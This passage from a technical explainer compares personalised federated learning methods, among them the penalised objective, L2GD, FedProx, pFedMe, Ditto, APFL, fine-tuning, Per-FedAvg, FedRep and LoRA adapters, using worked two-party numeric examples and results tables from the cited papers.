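| Data | Parties | Global | Local | Multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone sensors, sitting or not | 30 people | 2.23 | 1.34 | 0.46 |
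| Google Glass, eating or not | 38 people | 5.34 | 4.92 | 2.02 |
| Roadside sensors, type of vehicle | 23 sensors | 13.4 | 7.81 | 6.59 |

The global model performed worst on all three and the multi-task model performed best. The global model was linear, and a more flexible one might have closed some of the gap.

MOCHA has limits that later methods try to remove. It needs convex losses, which excludes neural networks. The server also needs to see each party's model to estimate how the models are related, whereas secure aggregation would show it only their sum. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* adds that most multi-task algorithms assume every party takes part in every round and keeps its model between rounds, which hospitals can do but phones mostly can't. The paper suggests treating a group of parties as one task, which gives a middle ground between one shared model and a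 separate model for each party.

### The penalised objective

A simpler approach does without the relationships and ties every party to one centre, c:

minimise over w₁, ..., wₘ and c: Σᵢ [Lᵢ(wᵢ) + (λ/2)‖wᵢ − c‖²].

This is the penalised objective. For any given set of models, the best c is their average, so some papers write the average in place of c. The parties have equal weight here, but one can also weight each bracket by the party's sample count.

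At λ = 0 the penalty disappears, and each party optimises only its local objective. As λ → ∞ the penalty forces the models to become equal, and the best value for them to share is the global model. In the two-party example, the local optima are 0 and 10 and the global optimum is 9. The solutions in between are as follows.

| λ | Party 1's model | Party 2's model | Centre | Total loss without the penalty |
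|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 9.95 | 5.21 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 3.21 | 9.64 | 6.43 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 7.50 | 9.17 | 8.33 | 31 |
| 100 | 8.84 | 9.02 | 8.93 | 43 |
| ∞ | 9 | 9 | 9 | 45 |

The same λ affects the two parties differently. If a party's loss is quadratic with curvature a, its personalised model is

wᵢ = (a · local model + λ · c)/(a + λ).

With λ = 1, party 2 (curvature 9) gives its local model 90% of the weight, and party 1 (curvature 1) gives its own only 50%. In a model with many parameters, the weighting is determined separately in each direction. For example, if a hospital has treated few patients with some drug, its loss is almost flat in that drug's coefficient, so it takes the coefficient mostly from the centre. It stays close to its own estimates where it has plenty of evidence.

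### What the optimal models look like

In *Federated Learning of a Mixture of Global and Local Models*, Hanzely and Richtárik (2020) study this objective for smooth, strongly convex losses. They prove that, for any λ, the total training loss of the optimal personalised models is no higher than that of the global model.

If every party used the global model, the penalty would be zero, so the penalised objective would equal the global model's total loss. The optimal personalised models give the objective a value at least as low. The penalty can't be negative, so their loss alone is also no higher than the global model's. Hanzely and Richtárik also show that the personalised models' loss never falls as λ increases, as in the table.

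The guarantee covers only the total loss, so a single party can still do worse with a personalised model than with the global one. If a third party joins the example with loss ½(w − 9)², its local optimum is the same as the global one. The global model is still 9 and gives this party zero loss. With λ = 1, the centre is at 7.11, which pulls the third party's personalised model down to 8.05. The total loss falls from 45 to 7.1, but the third party's loss rises from zero to 0.45.

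A lower training loss does not show that the mixture is better on new data. The training loss is lowest at λ = 0, where the parties do not cooperate, so using it to prefer the mixture to the global model would give even more reason to prefer local models. In Donahue and Kleinberg's example, a hospital with 5 samples fits those samples best with its own average, yet its expected error is 2, compared with 1.3 for the pooled average. Hanzely and Richtárik themselves say that purely local models are rarely useful. Any proof that a mixture generalises better must account for sampling error, which these theorems do not.

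Another of their results describes each model exactly:

wᵢ = c − (1/λ)∇Lᵢ(wᵢ).

Each party's model is the average model minus one step along the party's own gradient, with step size 1/λ. In the example with λ = 1, the average model is 6.43 and the gradients are 3.21 for party 1 and −3.21 for party 2, so their models are 6.43 − 3.21 = 3.21 and 6.43 + 3.21 = 9.64 (up to rounding). The gradients always sum to zero, as they also do at the global optimum, but there every party's gradient is measured at the same model.

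The formula resembles MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which looks for a shared model that becomes good for each task after one gradient step. MAML uses the gradient at the shared model, while here the party uses the gradient at its personalised model, where the step ends. The difference matters if the step is large. With a step size of 1, following the gradient at the shared model takes party 2 from 6.43 to 38.6, far past its optimum of 10.

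Hanzely and Richtárik show that the centre approaches the global model as λ grows. The squared gradient of the global objective at the centre is at most a constant divided by λ. In the two-party example, the centre's distance from the global model, 9, is 36/(9 + 5λ).

### L2GD

Hanzely and Richtárik propose L2GD (loopless local gradient descent) to solve the penalised objective. Each party starts with a model, and a biased coin flip determines each step.

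1. With probability 1 − p, each party takes one gradient step on its own loss.
2. With probability p, the server averages the models and moves each of them part of the way towards the average.

The algorithm divides each step by the probability of taking it, so the expected step follows the gradient of the whole penalised objective. The parties and the server need to communicate only when the coin's result changes, because consecutive local steps need no communication and the server can carry out consecutive averaging steps by itself. For example, the sequence local, local, average, local, average, average, average, local takes two communication rounds.

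Let β be the maximum curvature of the losses and μ the minimum, as before (Hanzely and Richtárik write L for β). The best probability is p = λ/(λ + β). An averaging step then moves every model exactly halfway to the average, and a party takes 1/p = 1 + β/λ local steps on average before the next averaging step. To reduce the squared distance from the solution by a factor of ε, L2GD needs about 2((λ + β)/μ) · log(1/ε) steps. A fraction p(1 − p) of these cause a communication round, so the expected number of rounds is

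(2λ/(λ + β)) · (β/μ) · log(1/ε).

In the two-party example, β = 9 and μ = 1. Reducing the squared distance a hundredfold takes about 8 rounds with λ = 1 and 41 with λ = 9. The number of rounds rises to 83 as λ → ∞, the same order as for ordinary gradient descent on the global objective, and falls to zero as λ → 0.

These numbers leave out an error that remains however long L2GD runs with a fixed step size. The method reaches only a neighbourhood of the solution, which may not be small. Suppose the models have reached the exact solution, 3.21 and 9.64. The next averaging step moves each model halfway to their mean of 6.43, giving 4.82 and 8.04, and the local steps then have to move them apart again.

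A variant called L2SGD+ removes this error. Like SCAFFOLD, it stores past gradients and uses them to correct each step. It converges to the exact solution, and in tests with logistic regression it did so equally fast whether the data were shuffled or sorted by label. It also needs fewer rounds as λ decreases, but the number falls to about log(1/ε) instead of zero. Each round of the basic version sends three times as much data, although Hanzely and Richtárik describe an implementation that avoids this.

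### What local steps are for

Hanzely and Richtárik use L2GD to reinterpret FedAvg. Local steps reduce communication in practice, but nobody had proved that they beat gradient descent with one step per round on the global objective when the parties differ arbitrarily. A lower bound published soon afterwards confirmed that in general they don't. Hanzely and Richtárik conclude that local steps should be seen as leading towards a mixture of the global and local models, rather than as a method for the global objective. In their view, taking more local steps has the same effect as choosing a smaller λ.

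The two-party example fits this account quite well. FedAvg settles at 8.39 with two local steps per round and at 6.06 with ten. Neither value solves the global objective, but they are the correct centres of the penalised objective for λ = 10 and λ ≈ 0.65 respectively. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because with only one parameter some λ matches any point between 5 and 9. The individual models also differ a little between the two methods, with party 1's copy reaching 2.11 after its ten local steps and its personalised model for λ ≈ 0.65 at 2.38.

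The reinterpretation has two weaknesses. Hanzely and Richtárik call the differences between L2GD and ordinary local gradient descent minor, but their theory lets an averaging step move each party's model at most halfway to the average, whereas FedAvg replaces every party's model with the average in each round. They also save communication partly by changing the problem. At λ = 0 the parties need no communication because each model is fitted independently. A small λ therefore requires little communication, but it is only worth choosing if the parties' best models differ enough.

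Hanzely and Richtárik acknowledge that local steps can also help with the global objective if the parties are not arbitrarily different. Karimireddy and colleagues give one such result for quadratic losses, where the useful number of local steps depends on how much the curvatures differ.

### FedProx and the models it discards

FedProx also minimises the penalised objective if every party takes part and solves its local problem exactly. One way to minimise this objective is to alternate between two steps, each of which minimises over one of its two sets of variables while holding the other fixed.

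1. Hold c fixed and minimise over the parties' models. Each party separately minimises Lᵢ(w) + (λ/2)‖w − c‖².
2. Hold the models fixed and minimise over c. The answer is their average.

This is exactly a round of FedProx, though if the server weights parties by sample count, the objective needs the same weights. Neither step can increase the objective. In the two-party example with λ = 1, suppose both models and the centre start at 9, where the objective is 45. The parties' models move to 4.5 and 9.9, which lowers the objective to 20.7. The server then moves the centre to 7.2, which lowers the objective to 17.5. The next round moves the centre to 6.66, and the centre eventually converges to 6.43, where the objective is 16.1.

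Pathak and Wainwright objected that FedProx settles at 6.43 when the global optimum is 9. But 6.43 is the correct centre for the penalised objective, and in the last round the parties also compute the correct personalised models, 3.21 and 9.64. FedProx averages these models and then discards them. A personalised method can do the same computation and keep them.

This is why some theory papers call the penalised objective "FedProx". The name can mislead, because FedProx as published returns one model for everyone. In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) warn against confusing FedProx with their personalised method, which uses the same penalty. They note that at λ = 0 Ditto gives separate local models, while FedProx becomes FedAvg. This comparison assumes that FedProx's parties take only a limited number of local steps. If the parties solved their local problems exactly at λ = 0, the server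 would average the resulting models, giving 5 in the example.

### pFedMe

Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, solve the penalised objective by gradient descent on the centre. For each party they define

Fᵢ(c) = minimum over w of [Lᵢ(w) + (λ/2)‖w − c‖²],

which is the party's best penalised loss if the centre is at c. Mathematicians call this the Moreau envelope of Lᵢ. The method, pFedMe, minimises the average of the Fᵢ over c. Since each Fᵢ already contains the minimisation over the party's own model, this is the penalised objective again. In the example with λ = 1, F₁(c) = 0.25c² and F₂(c) = 0.45(c − 10)², and their sum is smallest at c = 6.43.

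The envelope is useful because its gradient is simple. If ŵᵢ is the personalised model that achieves the minimum for a given c, then

∇Fᵢ(c) = λ(c − ŵᵢ).

So a party that has found its personalised model also knows which way to move the centre. One round of pFedMe works as follows.

1. The server sends c to the parties, and each makes its own copy, cᵢ.
2. Each party takes a few gradient steps on a small batch of data to find its approximate personalised model for the current cᵢ.
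3. It moves cᵢ a fraction ηλ of the way towards that model, where η is a step size, and then repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. The server collects the copies from a random subset of parties, averages them, and moves the shared model towards the average or, if so configured, past it.

If ηλ = 1 and each party does step 3 only once, with an exact solution, the party returns its personalised model. If all parties report and the server adopts their average, pFedMe is then the same as FedProx. In practice pFedMe moves more gradually. For logistic regression on MNIST digits, Dinh and colleagues used λ = 15 and η = 0.01, so each copy moved 15% of the way to the personalised model, 20 times per round. Finding the personalised model took five gradient steps each time, which makes the local computation about five times that of FedAvg. In the algorithm as they write it, every party does this work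 in every round, even if the server doesn't collect its result.

The experiments used MNIST, with 20 parties each holding images of two digits, and synthetic data with 100 parties. Per-FedAvg, one of the methods compared, is based on MAML. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent with tuned settings.

| Data and model | FedAvg | Per-FedAvg | pFedMe, shared | pFedMe, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
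| MNIST, logistic regression | 93.96 | 94.37 | 94.18 | 95.62 |
| MNIST, neural network | 98.79 | 98.90 | 99.16 | 99.46 |
| Synthetic, logistic regression | 77.62 | 81.49 | 78.65 | 83.20 |
| Synthetic, neural network | 83.64 | 85.01 | 84.17 | 86.36 |

The personalised models did best throughout, but the comparison omits local models. This is a serious gap on MNIST, where a party whose data covers two digits needs only to tell those two apart and has at least about 870 training images.

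In *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning*, Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2020) got a less favourable result when they ran pFedMe on a similar two-digit split with their own network. pFedMe reached 95.9% after 100 rounds, while FedAvg's shared model reached 97.8% once each party had trained it for a few more steps. pFedMe's training loss was also over four times as high, so it may have needed more rounds (Dinh and colleagues had used 800) or a smaller λ.

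Dinh and colleagues prove that pFedMe converges for strongly convex losses and for non-convex ones, such as those of neural networks, but the non-convex proof covers only light personalisation. It requires λ to be more than about 2.8 times the maximum curvature β. Since wᵢ = c − (1/λ)∇Lᵢ(wᵢ), a party's model can then differ from the shared one only by a single gradient step of size below 0.36/β, which is small even for ordinary gradient descent.

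### Ditto

In the penalised objective, personalisation changes the shared model. The centre has to be the average of the personalised models, which is why it moves from 9 to 6.43 in the example. Ditto fixes the shared model first. It takes w⋆, the solution of the global objective, and party i then solves

minimise over wᵢ: Lᵢ(wᵢ) + (λ/2)‖wᵢ − w⋆‖².

As before, λ = 0 gives the local models and λ → ∞ gives the global model, but the solutions in between differ. With λ = 1, Ditto gives party 1 a model of 4.5 and party 2 a model of 9.9. The parties found the same models in the first step of alternating minimisation from 9. FedProx would then move the centre to their average, whereas Ditto leaves it at 9.

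Ditto therefore guarantees for each party what the penalised objective guarantees only for the group. Party i could choose wᵢ = w⋆ and incur no penalty, so its optimal personalised model can't have a higher training loss than the global model has on its data. The guarantee covers only training loss. The third party, whose optimum is 9, keeps a model of 9 and a loss of zero.

In practice the global model and the personalised models improve together. In each round of Ditto, a chosen party does the following.

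1. It receives the current shared model, wᵗ.
2. It trains a copy of wᵗ on its data in the usual way and works out the change.
3. Separately, it takes a few gradient steps on its own stored model, vᵢ ← vᵢ − η(∇Lᵢ(vᵢ) + λ(vᵢ − wᵗ)).
4. It sends back only the change from step 2.

Nothing from step 3 reaches the server, so global training proceeds exactly as it would without Ditto. This is Ditto's main practical advantage over pFedMe and L2GD, because a developer can add it to an existing system without changing the secure aggregation or the algorithm for the shared model, even if that algorithm is FedProx. Each party must do extra computation and store a second model. Errors in the global training also affect the personal models. If FedAvg takes two local steps and settles at 8.39, Ditto ties the parties to 8.39 instead of 9.

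A party could also fit its own model after global training has finished. For strongly convex losses, this gives the same result as training the two models together, so a phone doesn't have to keep its personal model between rounds. For neural networks, the two procedures can end at different solutions, and Li, Hu and colleagues found that training the models together tended to work better.

The methods with this penalty compare as follows.

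| Method | What the penalty pulls towards | What the party sends | Final models in the example, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedProx | The current shared model | Its penalised solution | 6.43 for both |
| L2GD | The average of the personalised models | Its personalised model | 3.21 and 9.64 |
| pFedMe | A shared model that personalisation also changes | Its adjusted copy of the shared model | 3.21 and 9.64 |
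| Ditto | The separately trained global model | An ordinary update to the global model | 4.5 and 9.9 |

Which centre is better depends partly on who else will use it. Ditto trains its centre to work without adaptation, so the developer can also give it to parties that have no data. The penalised centre instead minimises the loss that remains after each party has adapted it. Neither guarantees that the personalised models will perform well on new data.

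### Averaging a local and a global model

A more direct way to make a mixture is to take a weighted average,

α · local + (1 − α) · global,

with α between 0 and 1. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*, study this alongside two other compromises. One is to group similar parties and train a model for each group. The other is to train each party's model on its own data plus a weighted sample of everyone's, which means sending other people's records to each party. Averaging the models avoids this and needs no more communication than training a single global model.

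Mansour and colleagues average the predictions of the local and shared models, so the two can be of different kinds. A party could combine a large shared network with a small model of its own. With their method, MAPPER, they try to minimise the total loss of the averaged predictions by choosing the shared model, the local models and each party's α together.

Deng and colleagues average the parameters instead, in a method called APFL (adaptive personalised federated learning). Each chosen party maintains three models: its copy of the global model w, a local part v, and the mixture αv + (1 − α)w. It updates w by ordinary FedAvg steps and sends only w to the server, so global training is unaffected here too. It updates v with the gradient of the mixture's loss, so v learns a correction that helps the mixture fit the party's data and is not meant to be used alone.

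This creates a problem. If v can take any value, the party can cancel out the global part completely. To turn the mixture into any model u, it only has to set

v = (u − (1 − α)w)/α.

In particular, a party can choose v so that u is its own local model, which has the lowest training loss. Suppose α = 0.25 and w = 9 in the two-party example. Party 1 minimises its loss by choosing v = −27, which makes u = 0.25 · (−27) + 0.75 · 9 = 0. Party 2 chooses v = 13, which makes u = 10. The formula gives the global model 75% of the weight, but both parties end up with their own local models. The same happens for any α above zero.

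Deng and colleagues say that the mixture generally doesn't minimise the party's training loss, because it partly incorporates the global model. That is true if something limits v or training stops early, but not if the party solves the problem exactly as stated. Their convergence theorem leaves an error that grows with the weight on the global model, but this is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the mixture stays away from the local model. Li, Hu and colleagues also note that, without further constraints, such interpolation can reduce to local models.

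In practice α may mostly limit how fast the mixture moves towards the local model. A gradient step on v moves the mixture only α² times as far as the same step would move an ordinary local model, or a sixteenth as far when α = 0.25, so a mixture with a small α gets less close to the local model in a fixed number of rounds. Deng and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, are consistent with this. After 100 rounds the training loss was 0.154 for α = 0.25, 0.113 for α = 0.5 and 0.103 for α = 0.75, while validation accuracy stayed between 88.7% and 89.3%. These results include no model trained on one party's data alone, so they can't show how close the mixtures were to being local.

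APFL can also adjust α during training, by gradient descent on the party's training loss. But training loss is a poor guide to how much a party should rely on others. If v is the party's local optimum, the training loss is lowest at α = 1, however little data the party has. A party therefore has to choose α using data it did not use for fitting.

One way to prevent the collapse is to fit the local model separately, then average it with the global model. With α = 0.25, this gives party 1 a model of 0.25 · 0 + 0.75 · 9 = 6.75 and party 2 a model of 9.25. Mansour and colleagues describe this as common practice but show that it is not always optimal, because the two models are fitted independently. Another way, which MAPPER allows, is to make the local model too simple to undo the global one. For example, a local model that can only shift every prediction by the same constant can correct a party's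 overall bias but can't replace the global model.

A party can also keep its local part v close to the global model w by adding the penalty (γ/2)‖v − w‖² to its loss. The mixture's distance from w is α times that of v, so this penalty equals γ/(2α²) times the mixture's squared distance from w. When w = w⋆, this is Ditto's penalty with λ = γ/α². For α = 0.25 and γ = 1/16, party 1 chooses v = −9, and its mixture is 4.5, as in Ditto with λ = 1.

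## The case for fine-tuning a shared model or sharing only part of it

Ditto trains a global model in the ordinary way and ties a personalised model to it with a penalty. Fine-tuning is simpler because it drops the penalty. The parties train a global model with FedAvg, and each then continues training it on its own data. Another option is to split the model, so that all parties share some of the weights and each keeps the rest to itself.

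### Fine-tuning the finished model

To fine-tune, a party starts from the finished global model w⋆ and takes gradient steps on its own loss, with no further communication. This suits phones, and a party that joins after training can also do it. Cheng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning adds little overhead to FedAvg.

In the two-party example, fine-tuning to convergence would undo the cooperation, because each party would reach its local optimum (0 or 10) wherever it started. Large models behave differently because they can fit a party's data in many ways. Cheng and colleagues study linear regression where each party has fewer samples (n) than the model has parameters (d). Gradient descent from the global model w⋆ converges to the model nearest w⋆ that fits the party's samples exactly. It changes the parameters only in directions that the party's inputs cover and keeps the global model's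 values in the other directions.

Fitting the samples exactly also means fitting their noise. Penalised fine-tuning limits this by adding Ditto's penalty to the party's loss. As λ → 0, the solution approaches that of plain fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues derive the best value as

λ = σ²d/(r²n),

where σ² is the noise variance and r is the distance of the party's true parameters from the centre of all the parties' true parameters. A party should therefore stay closer to the global model if its data are noisy or few, or if it resembles the other parties.

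Their formulas show how much the penalty can matter. Suppose there are very many parties, the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, σ² = 1, and d = 2n.

| Squared distance from the centre, r² | Global model | Plain fine-tuning to convergence | Fine-tuning with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.56 |

These are expected squared errors on new data. When the parties are similar, plain fine-tuning has a higher error than the unchanged global model, because fitting the noise in a party's data adds more error than learning about the party removes.

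### Early stopping as a penalty

In practice fine-tuning usually stops well before convergence, which has much the same effect as a penalty. If a party's loss is quadratic with curvature a, each gradient step leaves a fraction 1 − ηa of the distance to the local model. After t steps the party has

(1 − ηa)ᵗ · global model + [1 − (1 − ηa)ᵗ] · local model.

If a penalty of strength λ keeps the local model close to the global one, the weight on the global model is λ/(a + λ), where a is the curvature of the local loss. Like the weight after fine-tuning, it is near 1 where the loss is flat and near 0 where it curves sharply. For small curvatures, the two weights agree if λ is about 1/(ηt), where η is the step size and t is the number of fine-tuning steps, so taking ten times as many steps is like making the penalty a tenth as strong.

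The match is only approximate. With η = 0.1 in the two-party example, one step takes party 2 from 9 to 9.9, which is exactly its Ditto model with λ = 1. Party 1 needs about seven steps to get close to its Ditto model of 4.5, but seven steps would take party 2 to its local optimum. No single number of steps reproduces the same λ for both, but each party can choose its own stopping point by testing its model on samples it held back from training.

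Kulkarni and colleagues describe a different restraint called distillation, in which the party trains its own model partly to reproduce the global model's predictions. This limits overfitting without directly constraining the model's weights.

Parties can also choose when to leave the shared training. In *FedSwitch*, Piana, Rini and Tomasin (2026) train radio base stations to recognise which region a signal comes from. Each station takes part in FedAvg until its loss stops improving, then fine-tunes alone. Piana and colleagues argue that other stations' updates help most at the start, and that the global model may later become less suited to a station's own surroundings. On simulated radio channels, their method was more accurate than standard federated methods. However, the rule relies on training loss, which can show that shared training has stalled but not that a local model will do better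 on new data.

### Training a model to be easy to adapt

FedAvg looks for a model that works well as it is. If every party is going to fine-tune, another starting point may be better. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning*, propose Per-FedAvg, a federated version of MAML. It minimises

(1/m) · Σᵢ Lᵢ(w − s∇Lᵢ(w)),

the parties' average loss after each has taken one gradient step of size s.

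With s = 0.1 in the two-party example, the best starting point is 1, although the global model is 9. Party 2's loss is so steep that one step takes it from 1 to 9.1, but party 1 moves only from 1 to 0.9, so it has to start near its optimum. After one step, the total loss is 4.05 when the parties start from 1 and 32.9 when they start from 9. Without the step, a model of 1 has a total loss of 365, about eight times that of the global model, so a developer should not give it to parties that cannot adapt it. If the parties take many steps, the starting point does not matter here, because both reach their own optimum from anywhere.

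In each round, the server sends w to a random subset of the parties. Each selected party repeats the following steps several times, then returns its w for averaging.

1. It takes a trial step, w′ = w − s∇Lᵢ(w), using one batch of data.
2. It computes the gradient at w′ on a second batch.
3. It multiplies this gradient by I − s∇²Lᵢ(w), which it estimates from a third batch, and moves w (not w′) against the result.

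The factor in step 3 accounts for how the trial step changes with w. It contains second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large network, so Fallah and colleagues test two approximations. The first-order version leaves the factor out, while the Hessian-free version estimates its effect from the difference between two gradients. Leaving the factor out makes little difference if s is small. With s = 0.01 in the two-party example, the exact method settles at 8.84 and the first-order version at 8.92. With s = 0.1, the exact method settles at 1 and the first-order version at 5.

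Fallah and colleagues compared these versions with FedAvg on two image datasets, each divided among 50 parties. Half the parties held equal numbers of images from each of five classes, and the others mostly held images of a single class from the remaining five. Every method took one gradient step before testing. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Local steps per round | s | FedAvg | Per-FedAvg, first-order | Per-FedAvg, Hessian-free |
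|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.01 | 75.96 | 78.00 | 79.85 |
| MNIST | 4 | 0.01 | 60.18 | 64.55 | 70.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.001 | 40.49 | 46.98 | 50.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.001 | 38.38 | 34.04 | 43.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.01 | 35.97 | 25.32 | 46.32 |

The Hessian-free version did best throughout. The first-order version scored below FedAvg in two settings, and by more when s was larger, as the example suggests. But the MNIST scores are far below the 99% that FedAvg can reach, so these models were probably undertrained. Fallah and colleagues also say the final step used the test data, so the scores are a poor estimate of accuracy on unseen images. In Dinh and colleagues' tuned comparison, Per-FedAvg's lead on MNIST was less than half a percentage point.

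Fallah and colleagues prove that Per-FedAvg converges for non-convex losses. It takes O(ε^(−3/2)) rounds, with O(ε^(−1/2)) local steps in each, to reduce the squared gradient of its objective to ε, provided the batches for the trial step are large enough or s is small enough. Their theorem does not compare the result with a fine-tuned FedAvg model, but Cheng and colleagues prove that the two perform equally well in their linear setting.

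### Why FedAvg's model adapts well

If FedAvg does not train for adaptation, it is surprising that its model adapts so well. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *FedAvg with Fine Tuning*, explain this by the features it learns. They assume that each party's answers depend on the d inputs only through k features, with k much smaller than d:

y = ⟨Bwᵢ, x⟩ + noise.

The matrix B defines the features, which all parties share, and wᵢ holds the k weights that party i puts on them. FedAvg trains one B and one set of weights for everyone.

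Suppose that p and q are features, and that half the parties' answers are p + q and the other half's are p − q. With one local step per round, the server's update to B depends only on the parties' average weights. The average answer is p, so training gets no information about q. With two local steps, the first moves each party's copy of the weights towards those that fit its own answers, which makes the weight on q positive at some parties and negative at others. The second uses these weights to correct B. Each party's weight on q has the same sign as q in its answers, so the corrections add up across parties instead of cancelling.

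Collins and colleagues prove that with two or more local steps, the features FedAvg learns converge exponentially fast to the true ones. With one step, they construct cases where the learned features always stay at least 70% as far from the true ones as they were at the start. The convergence proof assumes that the parties compute exact expected gradients, that training starts from a suitable point, and that the parties' weights differ in all k directions. Convergence is faster when the weights are more diverse. Multiple local steps therefore let FedAvg learn the right features, even though they also leave it with the wrong global model.

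A simulation with 40 parties, 100 inputs and five features shows the same trade-off. One-step training converged to a stationary point of the global objective and FedAvg did not, but FedAvg's model had the lower error after a new party fine-tuned it. Collins and colleagues also trained image networks on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them for new parties with only the other 20. FedAvg with 50 local steps per round clearly beat one-step training with the same total number of steps. They did not compare FedAvg with other personalised methods, so the results support taking multiple local steps but not choosing fine-tuning over those methods.

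### A shared body and private heads

A neural network's early layers, called the body, turn an input into features, and its last layer or layers, called the head, turn those features into an answer. If the features are what the parties have in common, they could share only the body. FedPer, a 2019 method, does this and keeps each party's head private.

1. The server sends the current body to the chosen parties.
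2. Each party attaches its own head and trains both together on its data.
3. It returns the body and keeps the head.
4. The server averages the bodies, weighted by sample count.

Kulkarni and colleagues contrast FedPer with fine-tuning, which first trains every layer on everyone's data. FedPer keeps the heads private from the start, so the parties send less in each round, but they have to store their heads permanently, as the survey *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) points out. A party with no labelled data gets the shared body but has no head to use with it.

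Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, change step 2. In their method, FedRep, a party first makes many updates to its head with the body fixed, and then updates the body with the head fixed. The change to the body then reflects a head that already suits the party. Written as one objective, with φ for the body and hᵢ for party i's head, FedRep solves

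minimise over φ: (1/m) · Σᵢ [minimum over hᵢ of Lᵢ(hᵢ, φ)].

Sharing the body works if the parties need the same features but different final decisions. Hospitals might look for the same signs in an X-ray but use different thresholds for calling it abnormal. In the linear setting with shared features, the best global model uses the average of the parties' weights, so its error grows with the differences between those weights, however much data the parties have. Giving each party a private head can remove this error.

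The other gain is that each party needs less data. A party that learns all d parameters by itself needs a number of samples proportional to d. Collins and colleagues prove that with FedRep the number per party grows only as d/m + log m, where m is the number of parties. For d = 1,000 and m = 100, this expression is about 15, although it leaves out factors that do not depend on d or m. A new party that receives the finished body has to learn only k weights.

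The assumption can also fail. Hospitals with different scanners, for example, may need different features but the same final decision. LG-FedAvg, from the same period, does the opposite, keeping the bodies private and sharing the head. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the last layer may not be the right place to divide the network. *FedPerfix* (2023) found that the classification layer and the self-attention layers, which relate the parts of an input to each other, were the most sensitive to personalisation in vision transformers.

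### Making one more layer private at each stage

In *Federated Ensemble Learning with Progressive Model Personalization*, Emrani, Najafi and Motahari (2026) train four models in stages of many rounds each, instead of choosing a single dividing line between the shared and personalised parts of a model.

1. In the first stage, the parties train a fully shared model with FedAvg.
2. In each later stage, they start from the previous model and make one more layer private, counting back from the output.
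3. They also shrink the private layers, either by making them narrower or by replacing their weight matrices with simpler approximations.
4. Between stages, each party gives more weight to the samples that its models so far get wrong, a technique called boosting.

A party's final prediction is a weighted combination of all four models' predictions.

Emrani and colleagues bound how far the method's training loss can be from the lowest expected loss that such models could reach with unlimited data. For T stages, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

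√( Σₜ Cₜ/(mn) + Σₜ cₜ/n + T/n ),

where Cₜ measures the complexity of the shared layers at stage t and cₜ that of the private ones. Everyone's mn samples help to fit the shared layers, but only n samples fit each party's private layers. With 100 parties, a private layer therefore adds as much to the bound as a shared layer 100 times as complex, which is the reason for shrinking the layers that become private. For T = 1 and a fixed private head, the bound also covers FedRep with nonlinear networks. Emrani and colleagues acknowledge that complexity bounds like this can be too loose to be informative for real networks.

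They tested the method with 100 parties and ran all methods for the same number of rounds. In most rounds, a tenth of the parties took part. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. For images, the column headings show how many classes each party held.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2 | CIFAR-10, 5 | CIFAR-100, 5 | CIFAR-100, 20 | EMNIST letters, 10 | Sent140 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local models | 81.66 | 59.36 | 72.61 | 36.05 | 72.40 | 71.13 |
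| FedAvg | 56.23 | 61.43 | 27.25 | 34.29 | 81.99 | 65.21 |
| FedAvg, fine-tuned | 86.58 | 74.44 | 78.52 | 54.76 | 89.26 | 74.24 |
| Ditto | 87.37 | 75.34 | 76.64 | 53.08 | 91.17 | 73.71 |
| FedRep | 82.16 | 69.29 | 73.52 | 40.81 | 77.42 | 74.46 |
| FedPer | 87.29 | 74.74 | 75.90 | 43.72 | 83.07 | 75.34 |
| Staged method | 89.17 | 77.58 | 78.70 | 57.60 | 89.04 | 76.43 |

The staged method did best in five of the six columns, but it beat plain fine-tuning by only 1.8 points on average. It also combines four models, while every other method in the table uses one, so each prediction can take up to four times as much computation.

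Fine-tuned FedAvg beat FedRep in five columns and was far ahead of both FedRep and FedPer on CIFAR-100 with 20 classes per party. This lead is probably because a private head has to learn 20 classes from only 400 images, whereas fine-tuning starts from a head trained on every party's images. Another test by Emrani and colleagues supports the idea that FedAvg is a good starting point. Training with FedAvg first and then making only the last layer private scored 51.58% on the same data, compared with 43.72% for FedPer.

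In a fixed split, making more layers private without shrinking them lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with five classes per party, accuracy was 76.41% with one private layer, 73.94% with two and 67.97% with three, and it fell in the same order on every dataset. The staged method was also 1.3 to 3.5 points less accurate without shrinking.

### Adapters for large language models

Large language models are too big for most parties to train in full or to send back and forth in every round. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's weights and adds a small adapter, which is the only part trained. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where A has only r rows and B only r columns. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and r = 8, a party trains and sends 16,000 numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero, so the adapter does not change the model's output at first.

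FedAvg can average A and B like any other weights, but multiplying the averaged A and B does not give the average of the parties' changes to W. Suppose that A and B are single numbers, both 1 at one party and both 3 at another. The parties' changes to W are the products, 1 and 9, which average 5, but averaging A and B separately gives 2 · 2 = 4. *FedLAFP* (Yi, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists two remedies. FFA-LoRA freezes A and trains only B, while FedEx-LoRA adds a correction for the difference. Both still produce one adapter for everyone.

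FedSA-LoRA personalises the adapter by averaging the matrix A across parties and letting each party keep its own matrix B. A computes r features of the layer's input, and B turns them into a change in the layer's output. This split is similar to FedRep's, but it is repeated inside every adapted layer.

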